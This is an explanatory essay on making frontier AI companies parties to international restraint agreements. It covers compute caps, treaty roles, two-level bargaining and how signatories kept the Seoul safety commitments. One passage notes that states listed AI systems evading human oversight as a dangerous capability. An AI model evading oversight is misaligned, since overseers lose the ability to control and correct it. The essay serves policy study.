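# Frontier AI companies as direct parties to international restraint agreements

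## What a restraint agreement is and how a company can be tied to one

A restraint agreement is an agreement between states to limit how fast, how far or under what conditions anyone develops or deploys advanced AI. So far, such agreements exist mainly as researchers' drafts. Governments would sign them, but their main targets would be the handful of companies that train the most capable AI systems. These companies own the models, employ most of the people who know how to build them, and see the results of internal tests before any government does.

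The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman argued in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that states must "welcome technology companies to the table", while conceding that these companies may lack the legitimacy that comes from democracy or a social contract. This leaves the companies' role open. They might sign the agreement, advise on it, or take no part and wait for legislation, and the legal consequences of these options differ greatly.

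### The frontier AI companies in late 2026

A frontier AI company trains models at or near the highest level of capability. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the US frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. China's field is wider and messier. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and others all maintain model families, and Gul says dozens of companies have competitive products. Europe's leading developer, the French company Mistral, came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of outside experts graded companies on safety.

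An agreement that covered only American companies would not restrain the technology for long, because Chinese companies are not far behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at around seven months. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported a ranking by users' blind votes for 16 to 22 November in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Google held the top three places, Meta was fourth, Anthropic was seventh, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd. Such votes measure taste more than ability, but only 39 points separated first place from 22nd. Under the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer the leader to Kimi K3 in about 56 of 100 comparisons.

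Much of what follows depends on how many companies an agreement has to reach. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thought that international governance could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies, because the cost of training would shut out everyone else. That still looks about right for the United States but doubtful for China. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field only in June 2026, and by the end of that month its model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul adds that Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips. A list of company signatories drawn up that spring would probably have left Meituan out.

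### What an agreement might demand

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) uses "restraint" to mean halting AI development, slowing it, or steering it in a safer direction, and points out that all three need largely the same systems for monitoring chips and training.

The most common proposal is a cap on training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals whose lowest thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some proposals require oversight above the threshold, and some add a second, higher threshold above which all training is banned. Compute is an attractive target for limits because it tends to rise with capability and because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

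A compute cap is also an incomplete limit on capability. Finke notes that even a cap set below today's levels would not pause progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the upper end, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 2 × 10²² a year from now, so any fixed cap would need frequent revision.

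An agreement could also impose a delay before training. In Belfield's scheme, companies would at first only notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval in advance, as operators of rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do. At the end, regulators would decide after independent tests whether the model could be released. Incident reporting would demand less of companies. Barnett wants developers to report incidents, new capabilities and stocks of chips to their governments.

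Each of these demands depends on information held inside companies. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, base much of their case against such treaties on this point. They argue that states would need deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code to check compliance, and that nobody is likely to grant it given the commercial and security interests at stake. This may be too pessimistic for a rule about compute, which inspectors can partly check from chips and power use. The objection is harder to answer for a rule about testing, because the outside tester needs access to the model itself.

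### The treaty terms

Four terms recur below, with definitions from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) and *Treaty Reference Guide*.

- A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law.
- Signature usually shows that a state means to go on with a treaty, without yet committing the state to its terms.
- Ratification is the act by which a state gives its consent to be bound, normally after it has obtained whatever approval it needs at home.
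- Entry into force is the moment from which the treaty binds the states that have consented, often once a fixed number of them have done so.

A state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending. Once the treaty is in force, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform it.

The Vienna Convention defines a "party" as a state, but it leaves the question open for companies because it expressly preserves the legal force of agreements between states and "other subjects of international law". Case law has varied on whether a company can be such a subject. For comparing roles, a party here is any actor that the agreement itself binds in its own name.

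### Five roles for a company

A company can be tied to a restraint agreement in five ways, counting the role of adviser, which ties it only very loosely.

| Role | Who owes a duty | Who can enforce it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | The company, under the agreement itself | The other parties, through whatever council or tribunal the agreement creates | A direct claim against the company, and any penalty in the text |
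| Signatory of a companion agreement | The company, under a binding contract that companies sign alongside the treaty | The other signatories of the contract, in a national court or before arbitrators | Damages, an order to stop, or a penalty fixed in the contract |
| Maker of a pledge | The company, by its own public promise | No court or treaty body | Criticism and loss of trust |
| Adviser | Nobody; the company is only heard in the negotiations | Nobody | There is nothing to breach |
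| Regulated company | The company under national or EU law, and the state under the treaty | Regulators and courts against the company; other states against the state | A fine or a halt for the company; protest or sanctions for the state |

A company can hold more than one of these roles. It may well advise on a text, issue a pledge while ratification is pending, and be regulated once the law is in place.

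### One broken rule under each role

Suppose a rule bars companies from training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without an outside test first. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report at that level. Because the model would not exist yet, the tester would have to examine the training plan, the security around it and the company's most recent finished model. Now suppose an American company, worried about a competitor, starts a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without calling in the tester, and the Chinese government finds out.

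If the company is regulated, its own government acts first. Belfield proposes that regulators halt a run that breaks the rules, penalise the developer and the data centre if they are at fault, and deny a company that refuses oversight the chips it needs for its next run. Denying chips is a weaker threat in a country that makes its own, as Meituan's model suggests. China has a claim against the United States, which promised to prevent such runs, but not against the company.

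Most of the drafts take this route. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), only states are parties, and each undertakes not to permit forbidden training by "any entity within its jurisdiction". That wording would cover a new developer from its first day. As precedent, the paper cites the 1998 US law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private industry.

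Enforcement is weak when a government does not want to act. Finke expects that, unless countries have some technical means of switching off each other's data centres, violations might lead to sanctions or to the UN Security Council, and great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions. So the company in the example faces serious penalties only if Washington is willing to impose them.

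Making the company a party is meant to close that gap. China, or a rival company that had also signed, could bring a claim against the company itself before whatever body the agreement set up, and the company could not reply that the duty belonged to its government. But the tribunal could not enforce its own rulings, so collecting a fine or stopping the run would probably still require the help of an American court. The United States might also argue that it had done its part because the company was itself liable, so the agreement would have to state explicitly that the company's liability is in addition to the state's.

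A companion agreement moves the dispute into contract law, where courts have long experience and judgments are easier to collect. A company that never signed owes nothing under the contract, and if only companies signed, a rival could sue but China could not. It is hard to put a figure on what a rival loses when another company trains an untested model, so a well-drafted contract would fix the penalty in advance or give the other signatories a right to an immediate court order.

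If the company has only made a pledge, it has broken its word and nobody can make it stop. A court might punish it for misleading customers or investors, but the court would be enforcing consumer or securities law, not the promise to test. The company could more easily change the promise before breaking it. Many such pledges are part of a safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, or a halt. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines, and that some now made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The institute called for a pause in AI development in 2023 and is not a neutral observer, but readers can check this finding against the companies' published documents. Axios concluded in *AI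 companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

An adviser that skips the test does not breach the agreement. It influences the agreement earlier, by helping to decide whether "size" means compute or something else, who counts as an outside tester, and how long the tester may take. Governments need that help, since few officials have run a large training job. But Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, much as they already lobby against regulation, and an adviser can do so during the negotiations. The danger is capture, in which rules come to serve the interests of those they are meant to restrain. In the example, capture might raise the threshold from the 10²⁶ FLOP the negotiators had intended to 10²⁷, which would make the company's run legal.

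### Two questions for every case

To judge whether a company kept its promises, we compare what it undertook to do with what it later did. We have to count quiet revisions as well as open breaches, because a company that rewrites a pledge before breaking it will appear to have kept it. If a company only advised, it made no promise to check, but we can ask whether the rule it helped write did what the states wanted.

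Including companies could make a deal faster or slower, and reasoning alone does not settle which. Companies can supply knowledge that negotiators lack, and a government whose industry supports the deal has a larger win-set, the range of terms it could get accepted at home. But each extra signatory can hold out for better terms. The effect may also differ between negotiation, ratification and implementation, so a company that slows the talks might still save time later.

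Delay matters more here than in most treaties. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers in which the stock of computing power keeps growing. The more compute there is, the sooner a secret project can reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other side has to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can be sustained only through month 18.9, though that figure depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. If compute and algorithms keep improving while diplomats negotiate over who may sign, the agreement they reach will be harder to verify than the one they began negotiating.

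## How governments bargain abroad and with their own companies at home

A government that wants a restraint agreement has to reach terms with other states and with the groups at home that could block or undermine it. Political scientists call this two-level bargaining. Robert Putnam set out the standard model in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), using the 1978 Bonn economic summit as his main example.

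At Bonn, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1% of national output, Japan to aim for 7% growth, and the United States to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each country, a faction already wanted the policy that foreign governments were requesting but could not get it adopted alone. American officials occasionally invited other governments to press the United States harder over its oil imports. The governments carried out almost all of the package. Putnam concluded that these changes required both foreign pressure and allies inside each country.

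### Putnam's model

In the model, each leader bargains with other governments at an international table and with legislators, government agencies and interest groups at a domestic one. For AI, the interest groups would include the frontier companies. The negotiators reach a tentative deal, which the domestic groups on each side then accept or reject. Those groups cannot amend it without reopening the talks.

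Putnam calls this second step ratification, a term he uses much more broadly than treaty lawyers do, to cover every formal or informal domestic decision on which the deal depends. If a government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, even if parliament approved the programme. By the same reasoning, a company that kept inspectors out of its data centres could undo an agreement that the US Senate had approved.

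A deal is possible only where the two governments' win-sets (the agreements each could get approved at home) overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. Their size depends partly on what domestic groups would lose without a deal. A company that expects to win the AI race loses little if the talks collapse, and will probably accept few restraints to save them. Size also depends on voting rules. The US win-set is almost certainly smaller when a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate than when it needs a bare majority.

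Putnam distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. Voluntary defection is ordinary cheating. Involuntary defection happens when a leader means to keep a promise but cannot because groups at home refuse. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, US negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress failed to ratify the change. Similarly, Beijing could trust an American president's intentions on AI and still doubt that the companies would comply. A government with such doubts will demand more in return for signing.

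Leaders can enlarge a win-set with side payments, which are benefits given in exchange for consent. To get the Panama Canal Treaty ratified, the Carter White House offered wavering senators benefits such as public works projects. A side payment helps only if it changes a decisive vote, so a large benefit for a group that already supports the deal achieves nothing.

A small win-set can be an advantage. A negotiator who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject a concession has a good reason not to make it. Putnam takes this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. In the Panama talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But if a win-set shrinks too far, it no longer overlaps with the other side's, and no deal is possible.

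Later research only partly supports the claim about small win-sets. Sophie Meunier and her co-authors attribute the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the institutional constraints on its negotiators. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* presents a formal model in which both negotiators face limits at home. In the model, a tightly constrained negotiator still gets a better deal from a loosely constrained one, but the opposite can happen when information is incomplete. That caveat matters for AI because few people outside the companies know how much delay the companies could bear.

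### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented. Governments A and B are negotiating a minimum delay for each new generation of models. A would accept 2 to 10 months and B would accept 3 to 8. Each government believes that a delay below its range would not be worth policing and that one above it would do too much economic or military harm. A has four frontier companies, each willing to accept 0 to 4 months. B's companies would accept 0 to 5.

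| Who has to accept the deal | A's win-set | B's win-set | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two governments | 2–10 | 3–8 | 3–8 |
| The governments and all their companies | 2–4 | 3–5 | 3–4 |
| The same, plus a fifth company in A that accepts only 0–2 | 2 | 3–5 | None |

In the same example, a veto at home can help a negotiator. Suppose A prefers a short delay, B prefers a long one, and they always settle on the midpoint of the range both can accept. Without company vetoes, they settle on 5.5 months. If only A's four companies hold a veto, the range is 3 to 4 months and they settle on 3.5. A's government gets a delay two months shorter because it cannot agree to a longer one. Once the fifth company also has a veto, A's government can no longer sign anything that B would accept.

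Verification could reopen the range. The fifth company may refuse more than 2 months only because it expects rivals in B to cheat. If inspectors could show that B's data centres were observing the delay, the company might accept 5 months, and deals of 3 to 4 months would be possible again. If verification also raised every other company's limit to 6, the range would widen to 3 to 5. Barnett similarly argues that states will probably agree to prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are restraining themselves too. The START treaties are a partial precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* relays the argument that routinely keeping models off the market for safety reasons would hurt the whole American industry, so Washington would need either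 an enforceable and verifiable treaty with China or some way of holding back Chinese AI.

A's government could also secure the missing month by offering the fifth company an inducement to move from 2 to 3. Anything it spends on the other four is wasted. The inducement could be access to advanced chips, which Belfield proposes withholding from companies that refuse oversight and from states without a certified regulatory regime. The offer is therefore also a threat, and a credible one, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. However, if the government rewards a holdout, the other four companies may notice that they could gain by refusing too.

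Alternatively, the agreement could take effect once four of A's five companies accept it. The range is then 3 to 4 again, but this leaves open what the fifth company must do. If it can keep releasing models without delay, the other four will probably withdraw their consent, since they agreed to wait because they assumed their competitors would too. So the threshold works only if A can impose the delay on the fifth company by law, in which case A did not need that company's consent. A threshold short of unanimity can also let a small group block an agreement. In the final months of negotiation over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy together had enough votes to form a blocking minority, according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023).

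### Formal and practical vetoes

The example treats each company's limit as absolute. Legally, that would be true only if the agreement made it so, for instance by requiring named companies to sign before it takes effect. Companies have no formal veto over an ordinary treaty, but they have a practical veto if they can make an agreement so burdensome or ineffective that the government gives up. If A's companies had only practical vetoes, the government could still secure a delay of 5 months, but only after a hard fight. *The Ratification Premium* points out that leaders can also bypass hostile groups by making deals with other elites.

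Published work on AI has mostly studied these practical vetoes and does not seem to have applied Putnam's full model. The closest attempt is *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold. It starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's idea that governments compete over whose rules prevail while struggling to enforce those rules against technology companies. In the paper's game, a government regulates first. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the activity to a country with lighter rules, and the government either tolerates this or extends its law beyond its borders. The paper predicts fragmented AI rules with occasional bursts of cooperation. Companies in the game react to laws and lobby over them but do not accept or reject a treaty, so the game gives no win-sets.

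Lancieri and colleagues argue that a threat to move abroad should be judged by what the company has to move, since moving is cheap for digital products and expensive for businesses with large physical assets that a state can seize. Frontier AI involves both, because a finished model is a file but training one takes an enormous data centre. A company can also separate production from sale, as Google did with Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and offered the service in Europe as well. An AI company might likewise train in a permissive country and sell everywhere. Governments can respond by extending their laws abroad, as the US Congress did in 2018 when it required American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they stored it. A restraint agreement that included most countries with large data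 centres would leave companies few places to train models.

Lobbying is probably the stronger weapon. Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies invoked the innovation race to press California's governor into vetoing a 2024 bill on AI safeguards, and that European companies invoked international competition to make the AI Act friendlier to themselves. ProMarket writes that Mistral partially captured EU regulators. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents companies asking Washington for regulatory relief while presenting themselves as essential to national security, and quotes Anthropic's leadership arguing that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries. That argument is much weaker if the same agreement verifiably restrains the adversary, so a treaty might meet less resistance than a purely national law. Barnett gives a reason to doubt this, which is that AI company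 leaders reached their positions partly because they believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and they expect enormous personal rewards from building it.

Companies can also withhold information. A company knows its test results, its costs and how long a delay it could survive, and its government mostly does not. It can therefore claim that it could withstand a delay of only 2 months when it could withstand 5. Putnam saw the same incentive among negotiators, who gain by understating their own win-sets. He also found that governments at Bonn usually misjudged one another's domestic politics. The reporting rules and whistleblower protection that Barnett recommends would make a company's bluff harder to sustain.

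Bargaining may also take place within the company. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) analyses the American debate over military AI as a contest among employees, managers and the government, in which all three must agree before anything changes. Change becomes harder as more parties must agree and their views diverge. A chief executive who signs an agreement may still have to persuade the researchers who would carry it out.

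### Moving companies to the international table

When a government bargains with a company at home, it can legislate over the company's objections or compensate it with something unrelated. An international agreement binds only those who consent to it, so if the states insist on having a company as a party, they give a formal veto to a company that could already block the agreement in practice.

This matters most when the companies disagree among themselves. One of Putnam's numerical examples applies easily to AI. Suppose 45% of the domestic groups would accept a delay before training but would rather have no deal than outside testing. Another 45% would accept testing but not a delay, and the last 10% would accept either. Under majority rule, either version can pass with 55%, so the government has two possible deals to offer abroad. If every group must consent, neither can pass. Disagreement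 among companies can therefore give a government more options when they take part only in domestic bargaining, but leave it with none when each must consent as a party to the international agreement.

The government also loses a useful excuse, because it cannot easily claim that its companies would never accept a fifth month of delay if the other side can ask them. Macartan Humphreys finds that dissent within a negotiator's own camp helps on issues where the negotiators disagree, while unity helps on issues where they agree. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about the length of a delay, Washington might benefit more from divided companies at home than from companies with positions of their own at the table.

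Companies from both countries might also side with each other. Putnam notes that the same multinational can appear at more than one domestic table, as when a mining company privately advises both its home government and the country where it wants to mine. A shared international table makes such alliances easier. In the example, the companies' positions on the length of a delay are closer to each other than to either government's upper limit.

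In return, the other state has less reason to fear involuntary defection, because it has heard the company accept the terms. Governments can get part of this benefit while conceding less if they consult companies as advisers. When the US Congress reformed its procedure for trade agreements in 1974, it guaranteed a straight vote on the finished text and created private-sector committees to connect industries with the negotiators. Putnam argues that this in effect co-opted the interest groups, because they saw directly what their demands implied. The government could still overrule the industries it consulted.

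### When companies want more restraint than their government

The companies in the example are reluctant, but a company may want a deal more than its government does. The 2026 dispute over a slowdown suggests this, as does the chemical industry's earlier support for a weapons treaty. If A's companies would accept 3 to 6 months and B would accept 3 to 8, but A's government refuses anything over 2 because it fears falling behind, there is no deal.

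In Putnam's model, the leader can veto terms that groups at home would ratify, as Woodrow Wilson did in 1919. Perhaps 80% of the public and the Senate favoured the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France would accept, but Wilson rejected them. The companies' support therefore changes the outcome only if it persuades the leader or makes refusal politically damaging. In the second case, B gains leverage because it knows A's leader needs an agreement.

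A company might act like the factions at Bonn and use foreign pressure to win an argument at home. It could also supply evidence that its government lacks. Drawing on recent histories of technology, *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. A leading company that sincerely wanted restraint would have both. But Putnam warns that foreign pressure can provoke a backlash, especially if the public sees its source as an adversary, as many Americans see China.

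A company's support for restraint may also be partly self-interested. The leading company loses less from a freeze than its competitors do. Lancieri and colleagues add that large companies sometimes lobby for international harmonisation because one set of rules lets them sell the same product everywhere. Either motive gives a company reason to favour some forms of restraint over others, though its support still has some value.

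### The Chinese state and its AI companies

Chinese companies probably have much less power to refuse. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts an American model of autonomous corporations and minimal federal regulation with a Chinese one in which the party-state keeps trying to centralise control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), comparing approaches to technology companies, describes China as having assumed "complete state control". If that is right, Chinese companies have no veto, and B's win-set in the example returns to 3–8.

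This should make a deal easier to reach, but it weakens China's bargaining position. Putnam observes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less able to claim credibly that domestic pressure rules out a disadvantageous deal. American negotiators can cite resistance from the Senate and from their companies, while Chinese negotiators would find it hard to claim that Alibaba would block a deal.

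China's government still has to bargain at home, though outsiders see little of it. Ratification in Putnam's sense does not require democracy. In Japan in 1930, the military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. In China, the armed forces, ministries and provincial governments might matter more than the AI companies. Fear of unemployment might also make some delay welcome. An essay in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance* describes a fragile youth job market in which AI is putting the most pressure on entry-level white-collar work. DesPardes' *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* attributes the lukewarm results of the US–China talks on AI in May 2024 to domestic conditions in both countries.

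The Chinese state has real power over companies, including the power to favour or exclude them. Lancieri and colleagues note that it reserves certain data about Chinese citizens for companies aligned with its views, and that Google and Meta left the country because they did not want to meet its requirements. It is much less clear whether Beijing knows what dozens of developers are doing in their training runs, and it depends on those developers' expertise. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on role-playing exercises, which can show only what their players found plausible. In these exercises, states usually competed through companies, and direct competition between states often required nationalisation because the companies were ahead in research.

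Company seats would mean different things for the United States and China, because American companies could refuse terms that their government wanted and Chinese companies probably could not. If Beijing can direct a Chinese company, the company's signature adds little to the state's own, and Washington might see it as a second Chinese vote. If Beijing cannot, the signature would be valuable, but Chinese officials would have to admit a limit on their control to justify it.

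### Time in each stage

A deal passes through three stages. Negotiation runs from the start of talks to the adoption of a text. Ratification, again in its narrow legal sense, runs from adoption to entry into force, and implementation runs from entry into force to compliance.

Including companies saves time if it adds fewer months to the first stage than it removes from the other two. Hypothetically, the three stages might take 12, 24 and 18 months without companies (54 in total), and 20, 18 and 10 months with them (48 in total). Including companies would then save six months if the talks succeeded. But if the extra vetoes raised the chance of failure from a quarter to a half, few governments would accept that risk to save six months.

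The case for including companies assumes, roughly, that talks take longer because there are more interests to reconcile, but that companies that have accepted the text have less reason to fight it in the legislature and can prepare early to comply. The development think tank ODI argues that agreements are most likely to succeed when they have real political support in advance, and that groups which resist change can become champions of agreements that reflect their interests. ODI is writing about political parties, bureaucracies and civil society groups, so applying its argument to companies is a guess, though a reasonable one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that private governance organisations operate across borders more readily than governments do. That supports a role for private standard-setters more than it supports having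 companies sign a treaty.

A company may, however, champion an agreement because it requires little of the company, in which case fast ratification and compliance would be signs of a weak rule. The Council of Europe's convention on AI gives some grounds for this concern. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), the talks began in spring 2022, took about two years, and included the private sector alongside governments and civil society. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and, as GPPi notes, legally binds only states that ratify it.

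The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* records concern that those talks would collapse after the United States asked to exempt private companies. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* explains that the compromise lets a state either accept the relevant provisions directly or adopt alternative measures. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the negotiating documents, concludes that the level of protection fell during the negotiations. But a government requested the exemption, and the same dispute might have happened with no companies present, so the case cannot show how the companies' own presence affected the timetable or the text.

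There is also reason to doubt that ratification would get faster. Legislatures delay treaties for reasons that companies do not control. The UN convention on migrant workers, adopted in 1990, entered into force only in 2003, despite an international campaign for it. Including companies as parties would also give legislators new questions to argue about, such as whether a foreign company could bring a claim against their state. And a company could sign the agreement while its trade association lobbied against ratification.

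The case for including companies as parties is stronger for implementation, because they run the data centres and would have to keep the records and admit the inspectors. But the benefit comes from their knowledge, which they could provide as advisers without becoming parties. Governments would need legislation anyway to cover latecomers such as Meituan.

Companies might not lengthen the talks at all. Without their advice, governments might adopt a testing rule that no laboratory could follow and then have to reopen the text. But any months that companies do add are harmful, because during the talks nobody is bound by even the limited duties that come with signature. Companies could partly make up for this by promising restraint while the talks go on, provided they kept their promises.

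## The company commitments made at the Seoul summit

Companies have already promised restraint ahead of any treaty. On 21 May 2024, as an AI summit opened in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments are only a pledge, but each company promised in its own name to stop developing or releasing a model if the risks became too great. Their later conduct is therefore good evidence of how far such promises hold.

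The first 16 companies to make the commitments came from six countries. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists nine American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China. The American companies Magic and Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported the Chinese additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris.

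The hosts presented the commitments as an extension of promises that companies had made six months earlier at the first such summit, at Bletchley Park in England. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024, less than a month before the Seoul summit, that three of them had not yet given the British testing institute that access.

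### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, commits each company to assess the risks of its most advanced models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company also agrees to set thresholds beyond which it would regard a severe risk as intolerable, to say in advance what it will do if a model reaches them, and to publish all of this as a safety framework in time for the Paris summit.

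The promise to halt is in the fourth of eight numbered paragraphs. For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and its tests might suggest that a new model can do this. The company then adds filters and tighter security and estimates the remaining risk. If it judges that risk to be below the threshold, it may continue. If no safeguard would reduce the risk enough, it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The company itself sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The text encourages it to take advice from its home government and outside evaluators, but gives neither a veto.

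The last two numbered paragraphs concern transparency. Companies promise to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models.

Two less noticed clauses matter more for a future restraint agreement. Under the first, a company's thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements that bind its home government. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, Anthropic and Z.ai would already have pledged to build it into their frameworks. The second allows a company's approach to the commitments, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to change, provided the company publishes the change and its reasons. The promise to halt is in paragraph IV, so on a literal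 reading a company may weaken even that promise as long as it explains why.

A second company document, the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), followed on 22 May and is reprinted in "The World and Japan" Database. Its signatories "acknowledge" their responsibilities and "affirm" the importance of safety, innovation and inclusivity, which is much softer language than that of the first text.

### What the states signed

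The states promised less than the companies did. At the end of the summit, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, which the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* summarises. They agreed to work with companies, civil society and academics to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, and to discuss proposals in Paris. The dangerous capabilities they named were helping non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. No state promised to stop anything or to make its companies stop. Ten countries and the EU agreed to set up a network for the science of AI safety, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024).

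China took part in the discussions in Seoul but did not sign the ministerial statement, which included a promise to discuss thresholds. Zhipu, a Chinese company, made the stronger promise to halt. This can be read as a point in favour of including companies, because Zhipu gave the hosts a Chinese signatory when they could not get the government to sign. But its signature did not bring in the rest of the Chinese industry. DeepSeek and Alibaba have never signed the Seoul commitments and joined a domestic set of safety commitments instead.

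The two texts were meant to complement each other, with states agreeing on thresholds and companies building them into their frameworks. The Paris summit ended without shared thresholds, so only the companies' own were available.

### How many published a framework

The promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 is the simplest to check because it had a deadline. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models and helped to invent this kind of policy, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At most twelve of the 20 signatories therefore met the deadline, including at most ten of the original 16, since Magic and Nvidia signed later.

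The number of companies with published frontier safety policies has hardly changed since, and METR still counted twelve in December 2025. Its list of *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework, more than two years after they promised one.

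Size and experience seem to explain much of the difference. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes guidance on writing these frameworks. All six published a framework, compared with four of the other ten original signatories. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found the same split for an earlier set of American pledges, with the six Forum members each scoring at least 66% and the other ten companies averaging 40.7%. Companies that already had safety teams could turn existing work into a published policy. Any agreement that relies on company signatures is therefore most likely to be followed by the companies that needed the least persuading, which limits what it can achieve.

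Publishing a framework also does not show that a company kept all its commitments. The campaign group The Midas Project graded the signatories days after the deadline. Its press release, carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), reported that most of the original 16 had not delivered everything they promised. Meta and xAI were among them, although both have a framework on METR's list.

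According to METR's breakdown, nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds as of December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development, but only those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft did both. So about a year and a half after Seoul, six of the 20 signatories had a published policy covering both halves of the promise not to "develop or deploy".

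### How outside assessors grade the frameworks

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI. It scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

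As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a young industry was always likely to score badly against the standards of nuclear power. Their second comparison is fairer. They calculated that a company matching the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 54% overall, three times the median. The companies could therefore do far better using only methods that a competitor has already adopted. The gap was widest in governance, where copying the leaders would give a score of 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

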